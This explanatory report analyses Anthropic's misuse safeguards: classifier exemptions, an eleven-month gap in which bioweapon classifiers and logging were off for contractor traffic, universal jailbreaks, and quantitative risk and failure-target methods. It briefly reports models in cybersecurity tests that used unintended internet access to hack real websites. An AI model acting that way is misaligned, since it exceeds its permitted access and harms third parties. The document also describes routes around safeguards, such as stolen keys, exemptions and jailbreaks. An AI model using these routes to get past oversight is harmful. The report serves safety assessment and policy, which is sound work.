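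Anthropic exempts manually vetted customers from its classifiers when the classifiers would block their legitimate work. In February 2026 it reported that one major life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions and that a few hundred other users also had them. It was also willing to serve models without the classifiers, on isolated government networks, to any number of authorized US government users with Secret or Top Secret clearances. It noted that millions of people hold such clearances, though a user also needs access to those networks.

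A second safeguard, the model's refusals, is also weaker for the government users, because Anthropic trains its government models to refuse less. In Anthropic's tests, one of these models sometimes complied with more than the company had intended. That leaves the government's own vetting and control of the networks as the main protection against misuse.

An attacker might also get an exemption, either by being approved as a trusted customer or by stealing an exempt customer's API key (the code that identifies the customer's software to the service). Anthropic considers this unlikely but "not implausible", and expects to grant more exemptions over time. It monitors how trusted customers use its models, sets security requirements for them, and pays outside firms to look for leaked keys. In November 2025 it also stopped exempting large organizations as a whole, and now exempts only those employees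 who can show they need an exemption.

That change matters because the risk grows with the number of exempt users. Suppose each one has a one in 100,000 chance per year of being an attacker or losing a key to one. The chance of at least one such case in a year is well under 1% with a few hundred users, but about 10% with 10,000. The real probability is unknown, and careful vetting could make it much lower, but vetting has to improve as the list grows to keep the total risk from rising.

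Anthropic's list of protections for Claude Haiku 4.5 and several older models included refusal training and ways to report dangerous answers, but no real-time classifiers. The company believed that these models would add little catastrophic risk even if attackers had full access to them. The safety argument for these models rests mostly on the capability tests, and if those tests are wrong, few other protections remain.

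### Checking that the filters are on

Anthropic sells the same models through its own service and through the cloud platforms of Amazon and Google, so a filter could work on one platform and fail on another. To catch this, Anthropic regularly sends identical test prompts to all three and checks that each platform blocks the same content. It also periodically inventories its models and where they run, to see whether the safeguards it has described still apply.

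These checks can reveal an outdated filter or a faulty installation. But they cover only the routes someone thought to include, and a test prompt may not run with the settings a particular group of users has.

A developer also has to decide what happens when a filter stops working. The system can refuse to answer until the filter is back, which engineers call failing closed, or answer without it, which they call failing open. In a footnote to the February report, Anthropic wrote that it would consider a period of failing open worse than one in which a universal jailbreak was available. It expected periods of failing open to be rare, but one had been going on for about nine months when it wrote this.

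### The contractor gap

Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that its blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms from May 2025, when it first deployed models with these classifiers, until April 2026. On these platforms, contractors paid through outside vendors talk to Anthropic's models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had access without these classifiers and generated about 133 million exchanges.

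The cause was a flag, a marker attached to traffic, that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the exchanges did not reach any of the company's review systems. A single cause thus disabled two layers, including the logging that might have revealed that the blocking had failed. Anyone who wanted to examine the traffic later had to go back to the raw transcripts.

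The gap covered about five times as many people as the largest exemption Anthropic had deliberately granted to a company, and the vetting was much weaker. The vendors screened the contractors, and Anthropic said many vendors could not have stopped even the less capable kind of attacker it plans for. The vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models, rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

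The Next Web doesn't report how Anthropic found the gap. The gap ended in the same month that an outside tip exposed another failure on the same platforms, but it is unclear whether one discovery led to the other. In that case, a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. They included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which was reachable for about two weeks without the blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

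To find out whether anyone had misused the larger gap, Anthropic had its Claude Sonnet 5 model read every message people sent during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might be dual-use, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

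This is fairly good evidence, since the review covered all the traffic and building a biological weapon would probably take many long conversations. The evidence is weakest for the red-teaming transcripts. Red-teamers are supposed to ask for dangerous things, so an attacker with that job would have looked much like the other red-teamers, and Anthropic had already identified the role as a way for attackers to get access. Only 30 of the 378 transcripts were checked. None was concerning, but at 95% confidence the full set could still include about 35 that were. The review also depended on Sonnet 5, which, like any classifier, misses some cases.

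The gap also changed Anthropic's view of its earlier assessment. In February, the company had rated its models' contribution to the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". According to the August report, that assessment had not considered the human feedback platforms as a source of risk, and Anthropic now rates the risk in February as low. The August report also raised the rating for the risk of harm from misaligned models from very low to low, but Anthropic attributed that change to incidents in cybersecurity tests, not to the contractor gap.

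Finding this gap also made Anthropic think it more likely that there are others it doesn't know about. Another case from the August report supports that view. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, describes how filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of the training data had the wrong settings for several generations of models before anyone noticed. These filters had a different purpose, but they also failed silently.

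Safeguards can also be absent during testing. In 2026 Anthropic investigated incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. The models had their safety training, but the evaluations had run without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic normally uses against misuse. Developers commonly turn off such safeguards in these tests to see what a model can do, but preventing harm then depends more on the barrier around the test environment. In this case, that barrier was faulty. By Mowshowitz's account, the models had internet access that nobody had intended and hacked real websites in three incidents, which Anthropic discovered only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its past tests.

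Mowshowitz argues that if someone claimed to have got around Anthropic's classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had avoided the classifiers altogether, without a jailbreak. The two reports lend this some support. Anthropic pays outsiders to attack its classifiers and had found few universal jailbreaks, while a route that required no jailbreak stayed open for eleven months. An attacker would still have needed to get hired to use it, and might never have learned that the filters were off. But tests that measure only how well a filter resists attack would have missed this route.

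A different check might have found the gap. A developer can compare the number of exchanges its models handle with the number its classifiers score, and investigate any difference that its list of exemptions doesn't explain. This doesn't measure how good the classifiers are, but it takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to guess where the gap is. Anthropic says it disclosed its failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps. When the report came out in August, The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

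## Estimating the harm a failed safeguard can cause

Many safeguard failures lead to no harm. Someone may get an answer the filter should have blocked and do nothing with it, or try to use it and fail. To turn a failure rate into an estimate of harm, a developer also has to ask how many people would try to misuse the model, how much it would help them, and how much damage they would do.

### Multiplying four uncertain numbers

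The expected harm per year is the product of four terms:

expected harm = number of attackers × chance that each gets past the safeguards × added chance of success × harm per success

The third term measures uplift as an increase in the attacker's chance of success. If the model's help doesn't raise that chance, this term is zero, and so is the expected harm, however badly the safeguards failed.

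Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 people a year seriously try to build a certain weapon with a model's help. One in ten gets past the safeguards, the help raises each of their chances of success by one percentage point, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. On average, that means one extra attack every 50 years, or 200 deaths a year.

In practice, all four numbers would be uncertain. The ranges in this table are also invented, but the range for the safeguards is the narrowest because that is the only number a developer can test by attacking its own product.

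| Term | Best guess | Plausible range | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers per year | 20 | 2 to 200 | 43% |
| Chance of getting past the safeguards | 10% | 5% to 20% | 4% |
| Added chance of success | 1 point | 0.33 to 3 points | 10% |
| Deaths per success | 10,000 | 1,000 to 100,000 | 43% |

(The last column is each term's share of the variance on a logarithmic scale, which suits numbers that are multiplied together.)

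If the errors in the four terms are independent, the combined range runs from about 6 to about 6,700 deaths a year. Most of that spread comes from the number of attackers and the deaths per success. Even if the developer knew the exact chance of getting past its safeguards, the range would still run from about 6 to about 6,200, so more red-teaming would barely improve the estimate of harm. But a safeguard that let through half as many attackers would halve the expected harm whatever the other terms were. A developer can therefore have good evidence that a safeguard cuts the risk by some factor without knowing how many lives that saves.

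Multiplying best guesses can also underestimate the harm. Expected harm is an average over all the possibilities, and in a range this wide the high end pulls the average far above the middle. If each range in the table covers 90% of the probability, and the logarithm of each term follows a bell curve, the average is about 1,900 deaths a year, nearly ten times the 200 from the best guesses.

### Why Anthropic worries most about sustained help

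What counts as getting past the safeguards depends on how much help an attacker needs. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and attackers who are individuals or groups with a basic scientific or technical education. Anthropic expects the most worrying projects to take these attackers weeks to months. It also expects them to need guidance throughout, with dozens of queries, because a novice who can't tell why a step failed has to ask.

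To get that many answers past the safeguards, the attacker needs a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak also has to preserve the model's ability, because an attacker who gets vague or wrong answers will probably fail anyway. Anthropic calls a jailbreak with both properties a "highly effective universal jailbreak" and treats both properties as matters of degree.

The easiest way to get such a jailbreak would be to search the internet for it, and Anthropic considers this the most likely threat. It thinks attackers are less likely to discover a jailbreak themselves, buy one on a black market, abuse a trusted customer's exemption, steal the model's weights, or assemble the help they need from harmless-looking questions.

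Small losses of accuracy can compound over a long procedure. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) describes a way to estimate how likely a model's instructions for building a biological weapon are to work, by multiplying the chances of success at each step. In an invented example, if each of ten steps works 90% of the time, the whole procedure succeeds 35% of the time. If a jailbreak makes the instructions slightly worse, so that each step works 80% of the time, the overall success rate falls to 11%. The drop would be smaller for an attacker who could repeat failed steps.

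Besides the drop in GPQA Diamond scores, Anthropic has evidence from its public challenge that jailbreaks make answers worse. On seven of the eight questions, the successful answers contained less of the expected detail than an unprotected model's answers. But participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so they had no reason to seek more detail, and Anthropic acknowledges that this probably explains much of the gap.

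The challenge is better evidence that one success doesn't make the rest easy. Even people who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours to answer the last one. They also had an automatic grader scoring their attempts, which a real attacker would not have.

### Whether a single session could be enough

Anthropic notes an objection to its own premise, which is that a non-expert might quickly get a detailed plan from the model and then carry it out over months without further help. In that case, a jailbreak that worked for one afternoon could be enough, and banning the account the next day would be too late.

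Anthropic replied that someone with weeks or months to spend is far more likely to benefit from repeated advice than from one short interaction. It provisionally left short interactions out of its main analysis, though it said it could not be confident about them. It repeated this reply in February 2026, adding that it also tries to block brief requests with its classifiers and that many jailbreaks degrade the answers. But it said it had less confidence in its safeguards if short interactions were enough.

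This reply shows that attackers would prefer sustained help, but not that they need it. If the safeguards limited an attacker to one session, the attacker would have to rely on the plan from that session, so what matters is how good that plan would be.

The closest evidence comes from planning trials that Anthropic describes in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and others also with a version of Claude without safeguards. Plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, against 25% for the internet alone. Anthropic reports that every participant's plan still contained critical failures, so apparently none was workable. Anthropic did not repeat the trial for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6, and a newer model might make fewer critical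 mistakes.

The objection also depends on how much a novice can do alone in a laboratory. Biologists rely on tacit knowledge, skill that is hard to put into words, such as recognizing by eye when a reaction has finished. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic found no sign that Claude helped, but everyone did surprisingly well, and it concluded that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many people think. The pilot was too small and its procedures too basic to settle the matter, but if Anthropic is right, novices need less help in the laboratory, which makes a good plan from a single session more dangerous.

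Anthropic's premise therefore looks reasonable for the models it tested, but it becomes weaker as models get better at planning.

### Turning red-team hours into a risk estimate

Anthropic did not quantify the harm, writing in May 2025 that it was "not currently feasible to make confident quantitative statements" about the risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), published the same month, gives the fullest published method for calculating the harm. In its example, a developer has a model that could help novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that, with safeguards, the expected harm stays below a threshold.

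The developer first compiles a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask. Skilled testers, paid according to their success, try to get the requests answered, and the developer records how long they take. The developer scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how helpful it is compared with an unprotected model's answer. Banning the testers would interrupt the test, so the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get around the identity checks. The result is a curve that shows how long the safeguards would delay an attacker for any number of requests.

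Next, the developer puts this curve into an uplift model. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year (*a*), the damage from each success (*D*), how the time that attackers are willing to invest is distributed (*f*(*t*)), and the chance of success after investing time *t* (*p*(*t*)). The risk is then

risk = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The integral is the average chance of success over attackers with different amounts of patience. Safeguards lower this average by slowing attackers down. An attacker who makes *Q* requests a day needs *r*/*Q* days to make *r* requests to an unprotected model, but needs *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days to make the same progress with safeguards, where *E*(*r*) is the extra time from the red-team curve. The developer calculates the risk with the protected model, subtracts the risk if the model did not exist, and compares the difference with its threshold.

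Suppose an attacker's project takes 60 requests at two a day, or 30 days with an unprotected model. If testers need 45 days to get past the safeguards for those requests, the project takes 75 days. If half of all attackers would persist for 30 days but only a tenth would persist for 75, the safeguards prevent four-fifths of the attempts that would otherwise have been completed, even though a patient attacker can still get every answer. The hours that testers report are therefore more useful here than a success rate per attempt, because developers can compare them directly with how long attackers are willing to keep trying.

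The developer also uses the estimate to decide when to act. Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer release the model only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. After release, testers would keep attacking the model, using any jailbreaks they find online or on black markets. If the estimate were heading above the threshold, the developer would have one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

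To check whether repairing safeguards within a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that made the safeguards useless. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. A real developer may need more than a month for repairs, though. Anthropic said in February 2026 that fixing the jailbreaks it had learned of privately had taken longer than it had hoped.

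The three months also depend on Anthropic's premise that attackers need sustained help. If one session gave them enough, a month would be far too long. Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, and they leave fast-moving harms to future work. They call their calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs. They also assume that the number of attempts per year stays the same however helpful the model is.

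### How wide the published estimates are

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report published by the research organization GovAI, covers only individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus and start an epidemic. In its first scenario, AI raises the share of science graduates who could make a virus such as influenza from 1% to 11%, and also helps them plan an attack. Righetti assumes that this would tempt more graduates to try, doubling the share who do. The estimates are for AI without added safeguards.

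In this scenario, the number of people able to make such a virus rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) reviewed the work and gave a median estimate of 8,000 deaths, with a range of 550 to 250,000. They had read Righetti's reasoning first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eleven independent estimates would be.

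The uncertainty grows with each step of the calculation. The reviewers' ranges spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for the deaths. Righetti attributes the wide ranges mainly to uncertainty about how many trained biologists would want to carry out such an attack and how deadly the worst epidemics would be. These unknowns belong to the first and last terms of the expected-harm formula, and a developer can't measure either by testing its model.

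The terms can also increase together. When Righetti raised only the graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. They stayed below 33,000 when only the share who would try was raised, to one in a million. With both increases, they exceeded 100,000. An estimate that changes only one term could therefore be much too low.

Other forecasts suggest that the risk grows more slowly than the model's usefulness in the laboratory. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected the likelihood of a large human-caused outbreak to double if a future trial found that language models improved laboratory performance fivefold. Most had slightly lowered their estimates of that likelihood after seeing the results of a real trial from mid-2025.

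In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if developers also kept model weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks, and if companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, but the experts didn't judge them separately, so the survey doesn't show how much of the benefit would come from AI safeguards. Most participants also expected that AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Since they misjudged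 something so easy to test, they may also have misjudged the effect of safeguards, which is much harder to check.

Estimates for cyberattacks are no more precise. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack by combining the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage. Nine security experts estimated the effect of AI on one kind of attack, ransomware against smaller companies. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. This may be partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit.

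The researchers also had a language model play the part of five different experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its quantities were as much as 70% lower. When multiplied together, these differences could make the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk differ more than tenfold. For two of the nine kinds of attack, the risk calculated from the simulated experts' numbers was lower with the AI of late 2025 than without it. This was partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates had, which cut off the high end and lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

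With ranges this wide, a developer often can't tell whether its product exceeds a threshold. If the limit were 5,000 expected deaths a year, Righetti's range would extend far above and below it. The models are more useful for showing which assumptions matter and where experts disagree. Anthropic says its own staff debate whether they can meaningfully estimate the size of the risk.

### Scoring a single jailbreak

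When someone reports a new jailbreak, a developer has to decide quickly how serious it is, without waiting for experts to agree on the number of attackers. Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale for this purpose, partly so that developers and governments can discuss jailbreaks in the same terms. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

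Anthropic adds up scores on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. Help that speeds up experts scores higher than help that is useful only to novices.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the method works on. A method that works on only one software flaw scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known method into a working attack.
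- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get the method. A public jailbreak gets the full score, while one that a trusted tester has kept confidential gets zero.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of the other axes. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which Anthropic can raise but not lower. It might raise the level if a fix will take a long time, if the jailbreak is worse when combined with another, or if a single answer is dangerous enough by itself, such as one that reveals a serious unknown flaw in widely used software.

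Because the scale's levels rise by multiples, adding scores is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent, so the scale works somewhat like the expected-harm formula. Capability gain corresponds to the added chance of success, while ease of weaponization and discoverability affect how many attackers get past the safeguards. But the scale leaves out how many people want to attack, which is one of the hardest terms to estimate, so it can rank jailbreaks but can't predict how much damage they will do.

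Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw that month, so a jailbreak that let a model find it then would have been serious. A jailbreak that lets a model find the same flaw today scores CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects it and attackers gain nothing from the model's help.

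This makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. But a developer's score can also fall when rivals release equally capable models, even if attackers as a whole have become more dangerous. In 2025, Anthropic used a fixed baseline for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, counting the harm that advanced AI adds to what attackers could have done with the tools of 2023. With that baseline, a rival's release does not make a jailbreak seem less serious.

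## Numerical targets for safeguard failure

A developer that can't estimate the harm from a failed safeguard could still announce in advance how much failure it will tolerate. Engineers in several older industries do this with exact figures. The nearest equivalent in frontier AI seems to be one sentence that Anthropic published in May 2025.

### Targets in other industries

IEC 61508 is an international standard for automatic safety systems, such as a device that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of permitted failure rates. The equipment maker PR electronics and Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* both list the following ranges.

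| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Factor by which it cuts the risk | Dangerous failures per hour, if in constant use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A company chooses the level by comparing the risk without the safeguard to the risk it will tolerate. Suppose a tank would burst about once every 10 years without its automatic shutdown, and the company will tolerate one burst in 50,000 years. The shutdown can then fail at most once in 5,000 emergencies, or 0.02% of the time, which requires SIL 3. The 61508 Association tells executives in *The 61508 Senior Management Hymn sheet* (2023) that if a plant needs a SIL 3 system, its risk without that system is more than 1,000 times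 the tolerable level.

According to ABB, another equipment maker, a system reaches a level only if it has a low enough failure rate and also meets requirements for its architecture and for how it was designed and built. A broken shutdown system can look normal until someone tests it or an emergency occurs, so engineers include the time between tests when they calculate the failure rate. With yearly tests, a fault that appears at a random time goes unnoticed for six months on average.

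In aviation, the usual target for a failure that would cause a fatal accident is less than one per billion flight hours. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* traces this figure to the 1970s, when there were about four accidents per million flight hours worldwide. If a tenth of them came from faults in aircraft systems, such faults caused four accidents per 10 million hours. The industry aimed to reduce that to less than one. The last step, given by the International Federation of Airworthiness, assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 failures that could cause a fatal accident and divides the target among them, which leaves each with one per billion hours.

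Companies that run online services use error budgets, which cap the number of failures over a period. Google's *Embracing Risk* gives the example of a service with a 99.99% availability target, which can be down for 52.56 minutes a year. Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a game service with a 99.9% target, which allows 1,000 failures if it receives a million requests in four weeks. If the service exceeds its budget, the team halts all releases except urgent and security fixes until the service is back within its target. The team must also investigate any incident that uses more than 20% of the budget.

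Google introduced error budgets to settle arguments between developers, who want to release new features quickly, and engineers, whose job is to keep the service running. It did not derive these targets from the harm that errors cause. In 2006, it set a lower reliability target for YouTube than for its business products because YouTube was changing fast and new features mattered more. An error budget is therefore a choice about how much failure to accept and an agreement about what happens when failures exceed that amount.

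### Why AI safeguards are harder to rate

The industrial and aviation figures depend on long records of similar equipment facing similar hazards. Nobody could test an aircraft system for a billion hours (about 114,000 years), but engineers can calculate such a low failure rate from the known rates for its parts. Hazards such as metal cracking also stay much the same from year to year, and they don't change when engineers publish test results.

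Attackers find new ways to break filters. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes the January 2026 test of Anthropic's newest classifiers as the first test of the company's defenses that produced no universal jailbreak. In February, AISI developed a new method for attacking closed models, whose internal parameters outsiders can't see.

An AI filter's failure rate also depends on which attacks it faces. Before the launch in May 2025, Anthropic tested its classifiers on about 10,000 prompts, made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of these, and the 0.3% miss rate would put them at SIL 2. They blocked 98.3% of a set of attacks that outside testers had used successfully against an early version, which would put them at SIL 1. Against someone with a working universal jailbreak, they would fail most of the time and wouldn't qualify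 for any level.

Safeguard failures are also harder to count than server errors. A web server can record an error whenever it fails to answer a request, but when a jailbreak gets past every safeguard, the system has no record of the failure. Under Thurgood's policy, a team can disregard errors caused by penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems, but testers' successful attacks are most of the evidence of an AI filter's failures.

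### Anthropic's "1 day out of 5–10"

When Anthropic introduced its stronger protections, it wrote that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would "generally be available for 1 day out of 5–10, or less". It counted a jailbreak as publicly known if people could easily find it by searching the internet for terms like "jailbreak".

This figure was a forecast, which Anthropic introduced with "we expect". Anthropic did not promise to withdraw the model or do anything else if the figure turned out to be higher. If such jailbreaks were available "far more frequently" than expected, it thought it would very likely notice and "consider costly remediations". It didn't define "far more frequently", and it described its possible responses as illustrations, not commitments. It gave itself 30 days to investigate and correct any meaningful change that could weaken its safety argument, but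 it would also decide which changes were meaningful.

Anthropic's own policy came closer to requiring a limit. Under it, the company had to "prespecify empirical evidence" that would show the system was operating within the accepted range of risk. In response, Anthropic listed what it would monitor, including public jailbreaks, leaked credentials and the number of participants in its bug bounty, but it did not specify what figures would be too high or too low.

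One day in 5 to 10 is about 36 to 73 days a year. The total depends on how many jailbreaks become public and how long each one works before Anthropic fixes it. Anthropic said it could often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days, but that more fundamental flaws could take weeks to months to fix. The table shows how many public jailbreaks a year would match the forecast, assuming only one is available at a time.

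| Time to fix each jailbreak | Jailbreaks a year, at one day in 10 | Jailbreaks a year, at one day in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 36 | 73 |
| 10 days | about 4 | about 7 |
| 30 days | about 1 | about 2 |
| 60 days | fewer than 1 | about 1 |

The top and bottom rows describe very different risks. Anthropic expects an attacker to need advice over weeks or months, so having access on only 73 separate days would repeatedly interrupt the project. The attacker in the earlier example, who needs 60 answers at two a day, would take 30 days with constant access, 150 days with access one day in five, and 300 days with access one day in ten. The attacker would also have to find each new jailbreak as it appeared. But a single jailbreak that worked for 36 days in a row would cover the whole 30-day project, and the yearly average would still be within the forecast.

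Google makes the same distinction for online services, where a constant low rate of failures and an occasional complete outage can produce the same number of errors but do very different damage. A limit on jailbreaks would therefore need to cap how long each one lasts as well as the total. Anthropic did not specify the period over which to measure the total, but a short period would largely cap the length of each jailbreak too. Over the preceding four weeks, a limit of one day in 5 to 10 would allow about three to six days, so any jailbreak that stayed public for a week would exceed it.

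### What happened to the forecast

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic quoted the forecast and compared it with what had happened. After nine months, it knew of no public universal jailbreak for its upgraded classifiers. However, the ones it had found privately had taken longer to fix than it had hoped, and it was still working on the most recent. It concluded that highly effective public jailbreaks were "rare" and promised to revisit the subject in its next Risk Report.

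No public jailbreaks were seen in nine months, which is fewer than the forecast allowed for, but the slow repairs suggest that one could have stayed usable for some time. By the rule of three, seeing none in that period is compatible with a true rate of up to about four a year. Four jailbreaks that each took 10 days to fix would be available for about 40 days a year, which is within the forecast, but if each took a month, the total would be about 120 days, or a third of the year.

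The next Risk Report came out in August 2026. Neither The Next Web's article nor Zvi Mowshowitz's review on thezvi mentions a new figure for public jailbreaks or repair times. Mowshowitz found that the discussion of classifiers mostly repeated earlier reports. AISI stood out because it seemed much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. This somewhat weakens the February evidence, because Anthropic can only count the jailbreaks it hears about. If one outside team finds many that the bug bounty misses, attackers may have found some too.

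The August report also disclosed the contractor gap, which is hard to compare with the forecast. Anthropic considers a period without working classifiers worse than one with a universal jailbreak available, so by that standard the gap was a single failure lasting eleven months. But it affected only people with access to the contractor platforms. A numerical limit would need a rule for counting a safeguard that fails completely for a small share of users.

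### Whether a target could be justified

Anthropic argued in May 2025 that it was difficult to set a precise target because the risk could not be "grounded in solid real-world statistics". The company was uncertain whether AI would help individuals build and use weapons of mass destruction, and there was no experience from which to calculate how often this might happen. It therefore interpreted its standard as a duty to put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm.

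Trying to derive a target the way a chemical plant does shows how serious this objection is. In the earlier invented example, 20 people a year try to build a weapon, the model's help adds one percentage point to each one's chance of success, and a success kills 10,000 people. If society would tolerate an average of 20 deaths a year, the safeguards could let through 1% of attackers. But with the earlier ranges for the number of attackers, the added chance of success and the deaths per success, the permitted share could be anywhere from about 0.03% to 31%. The developer wouldn't know whether it needed a SIL 3 system or could use one too weak to qualify for SIL 1.

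The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from the usual probability analysis, because evacuations happen for so many reasons that their probability "cannot be determined". The regulator instead requires particular design features or specific demonstrations that the equipment is reliable. This supports Anthropic's view that a safety standard doesn't need a probability of disaster. But a manufacturer still has to meet requirements that someone else set in advance, and some of those concern reliability.

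Regulators can also apply an older technology's safety target to a new one. The European aviation regulator plans to apply the target of one failure per billion hours to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. Regulators can set this target even though air taxis have no long accident record. They can also check whether it is met more easily than AI developers could, because engineers can test many of an air taxi's parts separately.

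In their safety case for AI, Clymer and colleagues propose a maximum level of expected harm, with a month to act if the estimate is heading above it. This usefully settles in advance what happens when safeguards weaken. But the published estimates have such wide ranges that a developer wanting to release a model could probably find reasonable assumptions that kept its estimate below the maximum.

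Verbal ratings are open to the same abuse, and they give readers even less to check. Mowshowitz notes on thezvi that Anthropic's reports don't seem to strictly define "very low", "low" or "medium" risk. When Anthropic changed its rating for February from "very low but not negligible" to "low", readers could tell that the rated risk had gone up, but not by how much.

The August report does give some rough probabilities. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic considered well-resourced groups that might try to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. It put the chance that each group would try at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt would produce something much worse than Covid at 1% to 10%, and the chance that the weapon would be used, deliberately or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. With ten such groups, the chance of a catastrophe would be between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade,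 which matches the range Mowshowitz reports. The top of this range is 400 times the bottom, so the estimate couldn't show whether a developer was meeting a limit that fell within it. But it was specific enough to dispute, and Mowshowitz thought even 1 in 50 was probably too low.

Numerical targets are easier to justify for things a developer can observe and control, such as how long it takes to fix a jailbreak. Anthropic's objection to numerical targets concerns the probability of catastrophe, and doesn't prevent it from promising to fix every public universal jailbreak within a week or restrict access to the model. Anthropic also made a numerical forecast of how often jailbreaks would be available, even without knowing how much harm they would do.

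A developer could meet a limit of this kind by looking less hard for jailbreaks, since it can't count the ones it doesn't find. A second problem is that error budgets suit failures that each do little damage. Google contrasts an app that sometimes fails to load profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger, and considers it appropriate to take the second one offline while engineers fix it. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons is more like the second case, so a budget of 36 days a year may be far too large. A developer could avoid both problems by letting outsiders count the failures and by setting the limit on how long each failure lasts.

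### Whether other published figures could serve as pass marks

No current model would probably meet a target of zero jailbreaks, since Davies's team at AISI broke every frontier model it tried.

Developers publish many test scores, but a score shows whether a product passed only if the developer set a required score beforehand. In May 2025, Anthropic's classifiers blocked 64.6% of a public test of hazardous knowledge called WMDP, 72.3% of a virology test called VCT, and 100% of the material from an internal trial on planning an attack. The published report doesn't give a required score for any of them. Anthropic wasn't aiming for a perfect score on the first two, because they leave out the questions most directly related to building a weapon. Anthropic mentioned a target for false alarms that was stricter than the one for an earlier version, but it didn't publish the figure.

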